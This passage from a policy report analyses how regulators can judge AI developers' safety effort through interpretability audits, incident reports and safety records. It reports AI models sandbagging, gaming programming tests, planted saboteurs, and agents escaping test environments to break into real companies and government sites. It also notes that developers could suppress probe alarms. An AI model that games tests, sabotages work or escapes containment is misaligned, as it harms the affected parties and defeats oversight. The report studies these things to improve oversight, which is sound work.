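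The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using activations. Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models trained more thoroughly against confessing.

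Agents didn't always understand what a tool had found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

### False alarms

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted flaw, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would accuse a clean model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test run by the UK AI Security Institute that included clean models. Two of the five models sandbagged, meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could have. The other three were clean but had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

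The auditors had 160 person-hours and could read the activations of five models, two of which were sandbagging. They caught one of those two and wrongly flagged all three clean models. Their probes correctly detected one sandbagging model but were also triggered by the harmless quirks. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

Anthropic had more success with an easier test. It trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two clean models. A human auditor working with an AI agent correctly classified all five within two hours (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The human found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts,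 so this was mainly a test of behavioural auditing.

These tests are too small to establish error rates. An audit that catches all three flawed models could still have a true detection rate as low as 29%, and one that raises no false alarms on two clean models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 84%. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tested more clean models, and its method wrongly flagged 12 of 48 (25%). But those models were classifiers, and the method looked for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, so that rate may not apply to audits of language models.

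### Tools that work on planted flaws

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma model misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the program's variables.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked AI agents to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Agents with sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders did no better than agents with only the transcript. All three tools had helped in earlier tests with planted flaws, which are often conspicuous because they appear in the activations as ideas absent from the conversation. Natural mistakes usually come from something in the conversation, and the tools rarely revealed which part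 had caused them. Karvonen and colleagues also examined the four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had explained a behaviour, including the Russian replies. In each case, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

Results also depend on how researchers plant the flaw. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) gave small models harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food. Some models learned a habit directly from training data, and others by imitating a model that already had it. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the first group and 16.3% in the second, although both groups showed it about equally often. Behavioural audits have a similar weakness. Their success in *How to train your model organism* (2026) had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily the model put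 its planted bias into words.

A probe can also fail on a kind of flaw it wasn't trained to detect. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to tell lies from honest replies in four open models. When given one lie and one honest reply, the best-equipped probes picked out the lie about 99% of the time if it was the kind they had been trained on, but only 67% of the time if it was a new kind.

Tools that produce fluent text can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the problems of current oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained on the audited model's own activations can become unable to detect the concept the model is hiding. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder whose initial training used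 implausible statements. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible, so accurate reconstruction is not enough to show that the text is true.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports better results from six runs, in each of which the feature for a planted aim, such as promoting an invented dessert, ranked first. But the researchers ranked the features by comparing conversations that showed the aim with others that didn't, and an auditor who doesn't know the aim can't make that comparison. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that current tools for reading activations do not clearly help auditing agents.

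### What a clean result implies

Suppose 30% of models have a hidden flaw, and an audit detects it in 60% of those models but raises a false alarm on 10% of the clean ones. The 60% is close to the best AuditBench result, and the other two figures are assumptions.

Out of 1,000 models, 300 have a flaw, and the audit misses 120 of them. It clears 630 of the 700 clean models. Of the 750 models that pass, 120 are flawed, so a pass lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to 16%. An alarm raises the chance to 72%, because 180 of the 250 flagged models are flawed.

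Both figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If the audit found 22% of flaws, the average for the hardest group in AuditBench, a clean result would lower the chance of a flaw only to 27%. If the audit raised false alarms on 25% of models without a flaw, an alarm would raise the chance of a flaw only to about 51%.

Repeating the audit helps less than it would if the results were independent. Five independent audits would all miss a flaw only about 1% of the time, but some flaws are consistently harder to find than others. Using ordinary conversation, the AuditBench agent detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. Several clean results from similar audits therefore mostly rule out flaws that are easy to find.

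### From a clean model to a careful developer

As with accidents, luck plays a part in whether a model has a hidden flaw. Suppose 20% of careful developers' models have one, compared with 40% of careless developers' models. If half of all developers are careful, 30% of models overall have a hidden flaw, which is the figure used above.

The audit then clears 80% of careful developers' models and 70% of careless developers' models. A clean result is therefore only 1.14 times as likely for a careful developer as for a careless one, although it is 2.25 times as likely for a model without flaws as for a flawed one.

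| | Before the audit | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has a flaw | 30% | 16% | 72% |
| Chance that the developer was careful | 50% | 53% | 40% |
| The same, if the audit made no errors | 50% | 57% | 33% |

Even a perfect audit would be modest evidence of a developer's effort, because many careless developers have models without hidden aims. By the method used earlier for accident records, the information score is 0.0625 for the imperfect audit and 0.25 for the perfect one. Better tools can raise the score to 0.25, but a higher score would require auditing for flaws that depend more strongly on the developer's care. Nobody has measured how much more often careless developers' models have hidden aims, so the 20% and 40% are guesses.

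The auditor's choice of tools also affects how well a result measures a developer's effort. Suppose two developers each start with a 40% chance of a hidden flaw. The careful one runs the 60% audit on its own model and repairs any flaw it finds, which leaves a 16% chance. The careless one does nothing. An outside auditor then examines both models.

If the outside auditor uses the same tools and misses the same flaws, an alarm is about 3.6 times as likely for the careless developer as for the careful one. The ratio falls to about 1.7 if the auditor uses equally good tools that miss different flaws, because those tools also find flaws that the careful developer looked for and missed. To judge effort, an auditor should therefore check for flaws that well-known tools can find. To judge whether the model is safe to use, it should also try tools that the developer hasn't used.

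### Is granting access a sign of effort?

Deeper access can make an audit more accurate, though not always by much. Goyal and colleagues' probes identified the lie 90% of the time with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, and 92% of the time with only 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer of the model. Each additional layer added a percentage point or less. Access to earlier versions of a model may be more useful, since Szablewski and colleagues generally got their strongest results by comparing a model with a reference version.

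Access matters more if the developer might cheat. In another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a dishonest developer sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The models were small classifiers. An auditor who saw only their yes-or-no predictions could do no better than guess which answers were false. Access to activations made the false answers easier to detect.

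Willingness to give auditors deep access may be only a weak sign that a developer is careful, because developers also refuse access to protect trade secrets and users' privacy. Suppose an alarm costs a developer $50 million in delays. With the alarm rates above, opening a model to auditors costs a careful developer $10 million on average and a careless one $15 million. If one developer would pay $30 million to protect its secrets and another only $2 million, their decisions will depend much more on secrecy than on care. Better tools would make access a stronger signal, because a careless developer would have more to fear from an audit. If audits made no errors, the difference in average cost would double from $5 million to $10 million.

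The terms of access matter too. OpenAI let outsiders investigate after its autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A regulator that gave credit merely for allowing an outside investigation would treat this the same as months of unrestricted access.

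If a regulator required every developer to grant the same access, granting it would no longer be evidence of a developer's effort. The regulator would probably still gain, because it could better audit developers that would otherwise have refused. It might still learn something about effort from how well each developer had prepared, such as whether it had kept earlier versions of the model and searchable training data.

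### What audits can support today

An alarm from an oracle or a probe is a good reason to investigate further, but until it is confirmed it is too unreliable to justify a fine. If auditors can then get the model to show the flaw in its behaviour, a regulator has grounds to delay a licence, however hard the developer worked. A clean result shouldn't earn a developer much of a discount on its insurance or a reduction in its liability, since careless developers would get clean results nearly as often as careful ones.

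Large blind tests with many clean models would strengthen this evidence most. An audit would have to clear 29 clean models in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below 10%. Some of the flawed models in these tests should have flaws that nobody planted, and auditors who read activations should compete against equally skilled auditors who do not.

The tests should also include developers who have money at stake and know which tools the auditors will use. Taylor and colleagues' model-builders deliberately caused false alarms in probes, and a developer might learn to prevent real alarms in the same way. As with evaluation scores, a regulator could also compare the findings with developers' audited safety budgets. If the developers that spent more had fewer flaws that well-known tools can find, a clean result would be better evidence of effort than it is now.

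## Incident reports

Evaluations, red-team tests and interpretability audits look for faults that might cause harm. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, so a regulator doesn't have to guess whether the fault matters in practice. But the number of reports depends on how many incidents occur, how many of them the developer notices, and how many of those it admits to.

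### Why rare disasters reveal little

Suppose the yearly probability of a serious accident is 1% at a careful developer and 3% at a careless one, a narrower gap than the 1% and 5% used earlier. The careful developer is then (0.99/0.97)¹⁰, or about 1.23, times as likely to go ten years without a serious accident. After ten such years, a regulator that began with even odds would raise its estimate of the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to only 55%.

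An accident is three times as likely at a careless developer as at a careful one, so it would lower the estimated probability that the developer is careful from 50% to 25%. If a regulator punished every developer after its first accident, a quarter of those punished would still be careful.

Combining the records of many developers doesn't help much, because there are so few of them. Suppose the regulator wants to test whether one group of developers has a lower accident rate than another. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of developer-years it needs in each group is

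n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 600

In that time the careful group would have about 6 accidents and the careless group about 18. With five frontier developers in each group, the test would take 120 years.

An investigation into an accident can reveal much more about a developer's safety effort than the fact that the accident happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, but it had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. A regulator could reasonably ask why the company had no substitute for them, and the answer would be better evidence than the break-in alone.

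### Near misses

Near misses are more common than serious accidents, so they provide more data. Suppose each developer has 50 near misses for every serious accident, so that the careful developer has one near miss every two years and the careless developer has three. The regulator could then tell the two groups apart with about 12 developer-years of data from each, instead of the 600 it would need if it counted only serious accidents.

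Incident reports help predict disasters only if near misses and disasters have the same causes. A chatbot inventing a legal citation is a real error, but it is almost no evidence of whether the developer can keep a dangerous model inside a test environment.

In one well-known aviation case, a near miss and a fatal crash had the same causes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing in the same way on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

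The Hugging Face break-in also had precursors. According to OpenAI's report, in May its agents used Artifactory, an internal store of software, to communicate with one another in unexpected ways. In early July they compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get out of the test environment. A regulator that knew of the two earlier events could have asked what OpenAI changed after each, but one counting only serious incidents would have seen no incidents until the break-in.

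### Why a raw count misleads

Suppose a careful developer has 20 reportable events in a year and detects 80% of them, while a careless one has 40 and detects 30%. If both report everything they detect, the careful developer reports 16 events and the careless one reports 12. The careless developer has twice as many events but looks safer, and would at any detection rate below 40%.

Construction companies show the same bias. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) studied 38 contractors at one large building site in the United States. It compared the injury logs they kept for the federal safety agency with medical claims from the site's insurance programme. The contractors logged 3.11 injuries per 100 workers a year and did not log another 10.90 per 100 that they should have.

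Companies whose workers described a poor safety climate left out 81% of the injuries they should have logged, compared with 47% at companies with a good one. At those rates, a company with a poor climate could have 2.8 times as many injuries as one with a good climate and still log the same number.

The bias also affects trends. *Safety and Health Magazine*'s "Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned" describes a record 46 reports of accidental chemical releases in the United States over three months. We can't tell from the count alone whether there were more releases or more companies had learned to follow the reporting rule.

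A regulator can partly correct for differences in detection by comparing a developer's log with an independent list of events. Suppose users and outside researchers notice ten events at each developer. The careful developer logged eight of its ten, which suggests that its log covers 80% of events. Its 16 logged events would then imply a true total of 16/0.8, or 20. The careless developer logged only three of its ten, so its 12 logged events suggest a total of 12/0.3, or 40.

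The estimates are rough because there are only ten events to compare. The 95% range for detection is 44% to 97% at the careful developer and 7% to 65% at the careless one. The method also tends to overestimate developers' detection rates, because events that outsiders notice are usually easy for the developer to notice too. The regulator could supplement this method by staging harmless events and counting how many the developer catches.

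Outsiders have begun to compile lists of AI incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. On the same day, the research lab Transluce reported a failed attempt, apparently by OpenAI agents, to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

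### The incentive to report, and the incentive not to look

Suppose a developer knows about an event, and outsiders have a 25% chance of finding out if it doesn't report it. If the fine for an unreported event is $10 million, staying silent costs the developer $2.5 million on average, so it will report the event if the fine for doing so is lower than that.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of such a scheme. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to track down those who report, and those who report face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. If the fine for reporting is just under $2.5 million, an event costs the developer almost as much as before, so the developer has about as much reason to prevent one.

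But a developer can also choose how hard to look for events. Internal investigations produce emails, logs and witnesses, which make an event easier for outsiders to discover. Suppose outsiders would discover only 10% of the events that the developer never detected, but 25% of those it detected and hid. With a single fine of $10 million and no discount for reporting, an undetected event costs the developer $1 million on average and a hidden one costs $2.5 million, so the developer would save money by not looking.

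In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) analyse this problem for companies whose employees break the law. They compare strict liability, under which a company pays regardless of the precautions it took, with rules that reduce its liability if it had a compliance programme or reported the wrongdoing. Strict liability can leave a company worse off for policing itself, because the company pays for the wrongdoing it uncovers.

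A discount large enough to make a developer report the events it knows about may therefore be too small to make it look for others. In the example, the fine for a reported event has to be below $2.5 million for the developer to report what it knows, and below $1 million for it to look for more. The table applies three schemes to the two developers described earlier, and to the careless one if it detected 80% of its events instead of 30% and still had 40 events. It assumes that each developer reports every event it detects.

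| Fine for a reported event | Fine for an unreported event that outsiders find | Careful developer pays | Careless developer pays | Careless developer pays after improving detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | None | $16 million | $12 million | $32 million |
| $2 million | $10 million | $36 million | $52 million | $72 million |
| $0.5 million | $10 million | $12 million | $34 million | $24 million |

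The careful developer pays more than the careless one under the first scheme. Under the second, the careless developer pays more, but it would pay another $20 million if it improved its monitoring. Better monitoring saves a developer money only under the third scheme.

Once the careless developer has improved its monitoring under the third scheme, it gains less by preventing an event, because each one costs it an average of $0.6 million instead of $0.85 million. To offset this, the regulator could raise both fines in proportion, up to what the developer can pay, or leave the developer fully liable to victims for any harm.

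AI developers who document harm risk creating evidence against themselves. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database argues that companies are reluctant to document harm because plaintiffs' lawyers may obtain the documents. He cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

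McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liabilities. That might well make products safer, but it could also leave a regulator with less to review, since a developer that followed the advice carefully would leave little evidence of its failures.

### What happened when aviation stopped punishing reports

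In aviation, the regulator dealt with this by promising leniency and having another agency collect the reports. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system in which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report their own mistakes. NASA removes their names before it shares anything. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes, or pilots whom the agency has found in violation within the previous five years.

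The system has collected around two million reports. NASA warns against using them to measure how often something happens, because people choose whether to file.

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required aviation staff to report incidents but protected them from punishment and kept the reports confidential. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year (Nørbjerg, 2003, *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*). Flying in Denmark can't have become 60 times as dangerous, so nearly all of the increase must have come from people's willingness to report. A regulator that had fined the air traffic service for each report would have punished it for reporting more incidents.

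Incident reporting may be easier in aviation than in AI. A pilot who reports a mistake risks a suspended licence, while a developer may be risking thousands of lawsuits, which a regulator's waiver wouldn't stop. Pilots and controllers also report their own mistakes as individuals, so an airline can't easily keep all of them quiet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI (2025)*, which draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, counts among the main design decisions whether reports go to a regulator or a non-regulatory agency and whether to collect near misses.

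### What the AI records hold in 2026

Public collections of AI incidents are growing, but they are a poor guide to how careful any developer is. The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against treating clusters in the latest batch as a measure of how often harm occurs. One cluster arose because reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search local coverage there for older cases, and one entry in the same batch dates from 2020.

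Scams and impersonation form the largest group in that batch, with 27 entries. Most of their titles don't name the company whose tool made the fake, so those entries can't count for or against any developer. Only 11 entries concern AI agents or cybersecurity.

The OECD's incident monitor (2025), which draws on news articles, lists about 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. One entry is a study of how agents communicated in a simulation. Totals for past years also keep changing because editors are still adding old cases (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025).

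The biggest gap in incident reports is events inside developers. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies only 2% of the incidents in the database as occurring before a system's release. Yet the Hugging Face break-in occurred during internal testing, as did several others that developers disclosed in 2026. Journalists can seldom learn of such events unless the developer or a victim tells somebody.

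Official channels should fill that gap but so far do so only partly. California has a confidential portal for reporting critical safety incidents. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that state officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI has since asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents during model training and testing. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes an executive who says smaller competitors may struggle with the cost.

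Even a report that reaches the state may reveal little about the developer's effort. The law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't require the developer to report when it found out, what caused the incident, or whether the same thing had happened before. California announced further steps on safety standards and oversight in November 2026, so these requirements may change.

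Some developers now report more than the law requires. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company is also introducing a new process for staff to raise safety issues internally. If the process works, OpenAI's count will rise, and a regulator comparing it with the count of a competitor that reports less should remember the earlier comparison of 16 reports with 12.

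Nobody has measured under-reporting by AI developers as Probst and colleagues did for builders. Doing so would require a second list of incidents, such as insurance claims or the logs of companies that an agent has broken into. Atherton describes the public database as a fraction of the unreported or underreported reality, but the size of that fraction is unknown.

### What to penalise

One set of incidents from 2026 comes close to a natural experiment. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, ran hacking exercises in which models were supposed to attack a fictional company. The test environment had internet access by mistake, and in Google's case the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into real systems during these tests. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026)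 reports an Irregular spokesperson's statement that the Google incident involved the same security issues as the others, and that Irregular had notified the relevant labs in late July.

The break-ins are therefore weak evidence of which developer was most careful, because they had largely the same outside cause. They do reflect on all of the developers, since each had relied on the tester's safeguards. But each developer controlled its own response. Anthropic disclosed its incidents, and Meta followed about a week later. Google confirmed its own on September 18, some seven weeks after Irregular's notice and only after The Wall Street Journal had asked. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google thought public disclosure wasn't required. Google says it contacted the affected companies, so a regulator would need to know when it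 contacted them before treating the delay as concealment.

Lateness is a better basis for a penalty than the number of events because the developer controls it almost completely. But the regulator should measure the time from event to detection, which depends on monitoring, separately from the time from detection to report, which depends on candour. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics, and the prime minister complained that the company took too long to reveal it. Weak monitoring or reluctance to report could explain a delay like that, and each would need a different remedy.

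Fines for late reports should rise with the delay but stay well below the fine for concealment. Otherwise a developer that has missed the deadline has a strong incentive to hide the event permanently. The regulator also has to catch some concealed events, by inspecting logs at random or protecting staff who speak up, because a lower fine for reporting gives developers no reason to report if concealment is never punished.

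Developers should also be penalised for repeated incidents with the same cause. Suppose a careful developer repairs the cause of an incident 95% of the time and a careless one 60% of the time, and an unrepaired cause is equally likely to lead to another incident at either. A repeat is then eight times as likely at the careless developer, whereas a first accident was three times as likely in the earlier example. Luck is also less of an excuse the second time, because the developer has had a warning. McGregor similarly credits aviation's success to treating a first failure as a chance to learn, and pilots cannot use the American waiver for five years after a violation.

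The regulator has to define a cause broadly enough to recognise repeated failures. OpenAI's agents exploited a different flaw in Artifactory in the final break-in than in the earlier outage, so under a narrow definition nothing had recurred, even though agents had misused the same internal system three times in about three months. Developers will prefer the narrow definition, so the regulator should choose one before the first report arrives, perhaps based on which safeguard would have stopped each event and whether the developer had added it since the last one.

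## Safety documents and internal records

A regulator usually has to look at a company's written records to find out whether it repaired the cause of an incident. Developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to identify and limit catastrophic risks, and system cards, which accompany new models. Some also write safety cases, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk.

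All of these documents are self-reported until an outsider checks them against facts inside the company. A verified record is an internal record of the work itself, such as a log of computing jobs or a dated test result, that an independent party has checked. The checking matters more than the type of document, so a log that nobody has inspected is still only a claim, and a system card could become a verified record if an auditor traced each result back to the test that produced it.

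### What the evidence costs a developer that did no work

A document or record is stronger evidence of safety work when it is much cheaper to produce for a developer that did the work than for one that didn't. If a consultant charges both developers $200,000 to write a good safety framework, the framework is almost no evidence of either developer's effort.

Suppose a regulator asks for a complete log of a year's red-teaming. A developer whose staff did the work already has the log and spends $50,000 putting it in order. A developer that did none would have to invent thousands of attacks and matching model responses, staff calendars and computing bills, which might cost $3 million.

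The gap between the cost of faking a log and the cost of submitting a genuine one limits how large a reward can safely depend on the log. If a good log earns a $1 million discount on insurance, only developers that did the work will submit one. If it earns a licence worth $50 million, developers that didn't do the work will fake one too. Inspections widen the gap. A 20% chance of being caught and fined $300 million adds $60 million to the expected cost of a fake, provided the developer could pay the fine. That is more than the licence is worth, so the licence could then depend on the log.

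Language models are making logs easier to fake, because they can quickly write thousands of plausible entries. Entries are harder to fake when they have to match something the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's bill. If a developer also files a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an outsider, it can't rewrite the log once it learns what an investigator is looking for. The developer could still write false entries every day, but it would have to start before it knew which ones would matter.

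A published promise can also cost a careless developer more than a careful one, but only if breaking it is expensive. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Suppose a framework promises 30 days of testing before each launch, and a 30-day delay costs $20 million. A careful developer would have waited anyway, but a careless one can make the same promise, launch immediately and pay at most $1 million per violation, even if it is always caught. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe the law as one under which companies design and disclose their own practices and government bodies verify their claims. With fines this low, the law depends heavily on that verification.

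### Safety certificates

Other industries have judged companies by their procedures for decades, and researchers have checked whether companies with good documented procedures have fewer accidents. Under OHSAS 18001, a widely used standard for managing health and safety at work, a workplace earned its certificate by putting certain procedures in place and didn't have to reach any particular injury rate.

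*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) compared certification data from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury records. Certified US workplaces tended to be safer. This could be because safer workplaces were more likely to seek the certificate, or because the certified procedures prevented injuries.

To separate the effect of certification from existing differences between workplaces, the researchers matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek certification (propensity score matching). They then compared how injuries changed in each group (difference-in-differences). For example, if injuries fell from 8 to 6 at certified workplaces and from 8 to 7.5 at the matched ones, they would attribute 1.5 of the 2 avoided injuries to certification, a 20% reduction from the 7.5 expected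 without it.

Certification was estimated to reduce injury and illness cases by 20%, but workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer cases than comparable ones. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) reports that each additional case was associated with a 21% lower probability of adopting a health and safety management system in the next two years. Bureau Veritas sells certification, so it has an interest in the result.

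A certificate is evidence of care that a company was already taking because more careful companies choose to get certified. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, with more dangerous companies seeking certification. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, studied 5,147 Spanish firms. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 62, but the difference was not statistically significant. Certified firms had a significantly higher rate of fatal accidents, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees compared with 0.05.

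The certificates probably didn't cause those deaths, because certification was more common in dangerous sectors, where firms may have more need to reassure outsiders. If regulators rewarded AI safety certificates, the developers with the worst reputations might be the most eager to get them. A regulator should compare certified developers with uncertified ones that build similar systems, and check whether any difference lasts once the certificate is worth money.

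### Treatment records and death rates

Serious AI accidents are so rare that comparing developers by their accident rates could take more than a century. Hospitals have a milder version of this problem. In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) calculated how long it would take to tell a good hospital from a bad one using heart attack deaths, and how long using treatment records.

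Mant and Hicks imagined two hospitals with identical patients, each admitting 450 people with heart attacks a year. Clinical trials had already shown that four treatments, including aspirin, reduced deaths. They estimated that 30% of patients would die at a hospital that used none of these treatments and 14% at one that used them all. The first hospital uses none, and the table shows how much data would give an 80% chance of detecting that the second is better.

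| Death rate at the second hospital | Using deaths | Using treatment records |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1 year | Less than 2 weeks |
| 25% | 3 years | About 3 weeks |
| 29% | 73 years | 4 months |

In the middle row, the comparison requires 1,350 patients per hospital if it uses deaths, but only 27 if it uses treatment records. Treatment records are more sensitive because moving from no treatment to full treatment raises the recorded treatment rate from 0% to 100%, while the death rate changes by only 16 points, since most patients would have the same outcome with or without treatment. By the information score formula, one patient's treatment record provides about 34 times as much information about the second hospital's use of these treatments as whether that patient survived.

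This advantage depends on knowing which treatments work. Mant and Hicks warn against monitoring a process without evidence that it improves outcomes. They also left out things that no trial had measured, such as the skill of the cardiac arrest team.

Those omissions could matter. *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (2006) compared 962 American hospitals on their publicly reported heart attack measures, which covered drugs, counselling on smoking and the speed of treatment. Together, these explained only 6.0% of the variation between hospitals in death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates* reviewed 36 studies of death rates and quality of care and found that even studies with the same design reached conflicting conclusions.

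A low figure doesn't necessarily mean the treatments are unimportant. Suppose hospitals like those in Mant and Hicks's example differ in their use of the four treatments by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and nothing else affects their true death rates. With 450 patients each and about a quarter of them dying, treatment would still explain only about 13% of the variation in a single year's death rates, and chance would explain the rest. But a hospital could also score well on every reported measure and be poor at something nobody reports.

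AI regulators often can't say which safety work prevents harm, because most safety measures have no evidence comparable to the aspirin trials in medicine. Records of testing hours or safety spending can be good evidence that a developer made an effort, but much weaker evidence that its model is safe.

### Boxes ticked in advance

Mant and Hicks assumed the treatment records were accurate. Surgical checklists illustrate what can happen when records aren't. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted a checklist. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Yet almost all the hospitals had reported using the checklist more than 90% of the time, according to Patient Safety Solutions'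 *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, watched 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital and found one way that safety records can come to differ from what staff do. Nurses often ticked every box on the compliance form before the surgeon had made a cut. The box for the required debriefing at the end of the operation was always ticked, although the team rarely held one.

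The hospital wanted 100% of charts complete, and many nurses believed they couldn't finish a chart without answering "yes". A blank box could be returned weeks later as an error, sometimes to a nurse who hadn't been in the room. "You have to 'correct' something you were not in a position to see", one told the researchers. The health ministry linked its funding decisions to the reported figures, which nobody audited.

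A ticked box on the surgical safety checklist was nearly worthless as evidence that the debriefing had happened, because staff could tick it just as quickly if it hadn't. Ten Colorado hospitals used trained observers instead of self-reports to record 854 procedures. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, found that staff often didn't follow the checklist properly, although hospitals in the state had described it as standard practice.

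Whether a record is complete can be more informative than whether it exists. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found the form in 93% of patients' charts but fully completed in only 22%. It cites an earlier study in which the odds of death fell by 56% when staff completed the checklist but didn't fall when they left it incomplete. Completing the checklist may not have caused all of that difference, since teams have less time for forms when a patient is in danger. But a regulator that checked only whether the form was there would have missed the difference.

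### Grades for developers' documents

Several outside groups grade AI developers, mostly using documents that the companies publish. The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, without fixed weights for the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each.

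Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded only the published safety frameworks. They scored each of 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored how much 13 companies disclose about their training data, computing power, testing and other matters. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned eight promises from 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company received a point for each question if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it had kept that part of the promise.

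| Grading | What it covers | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
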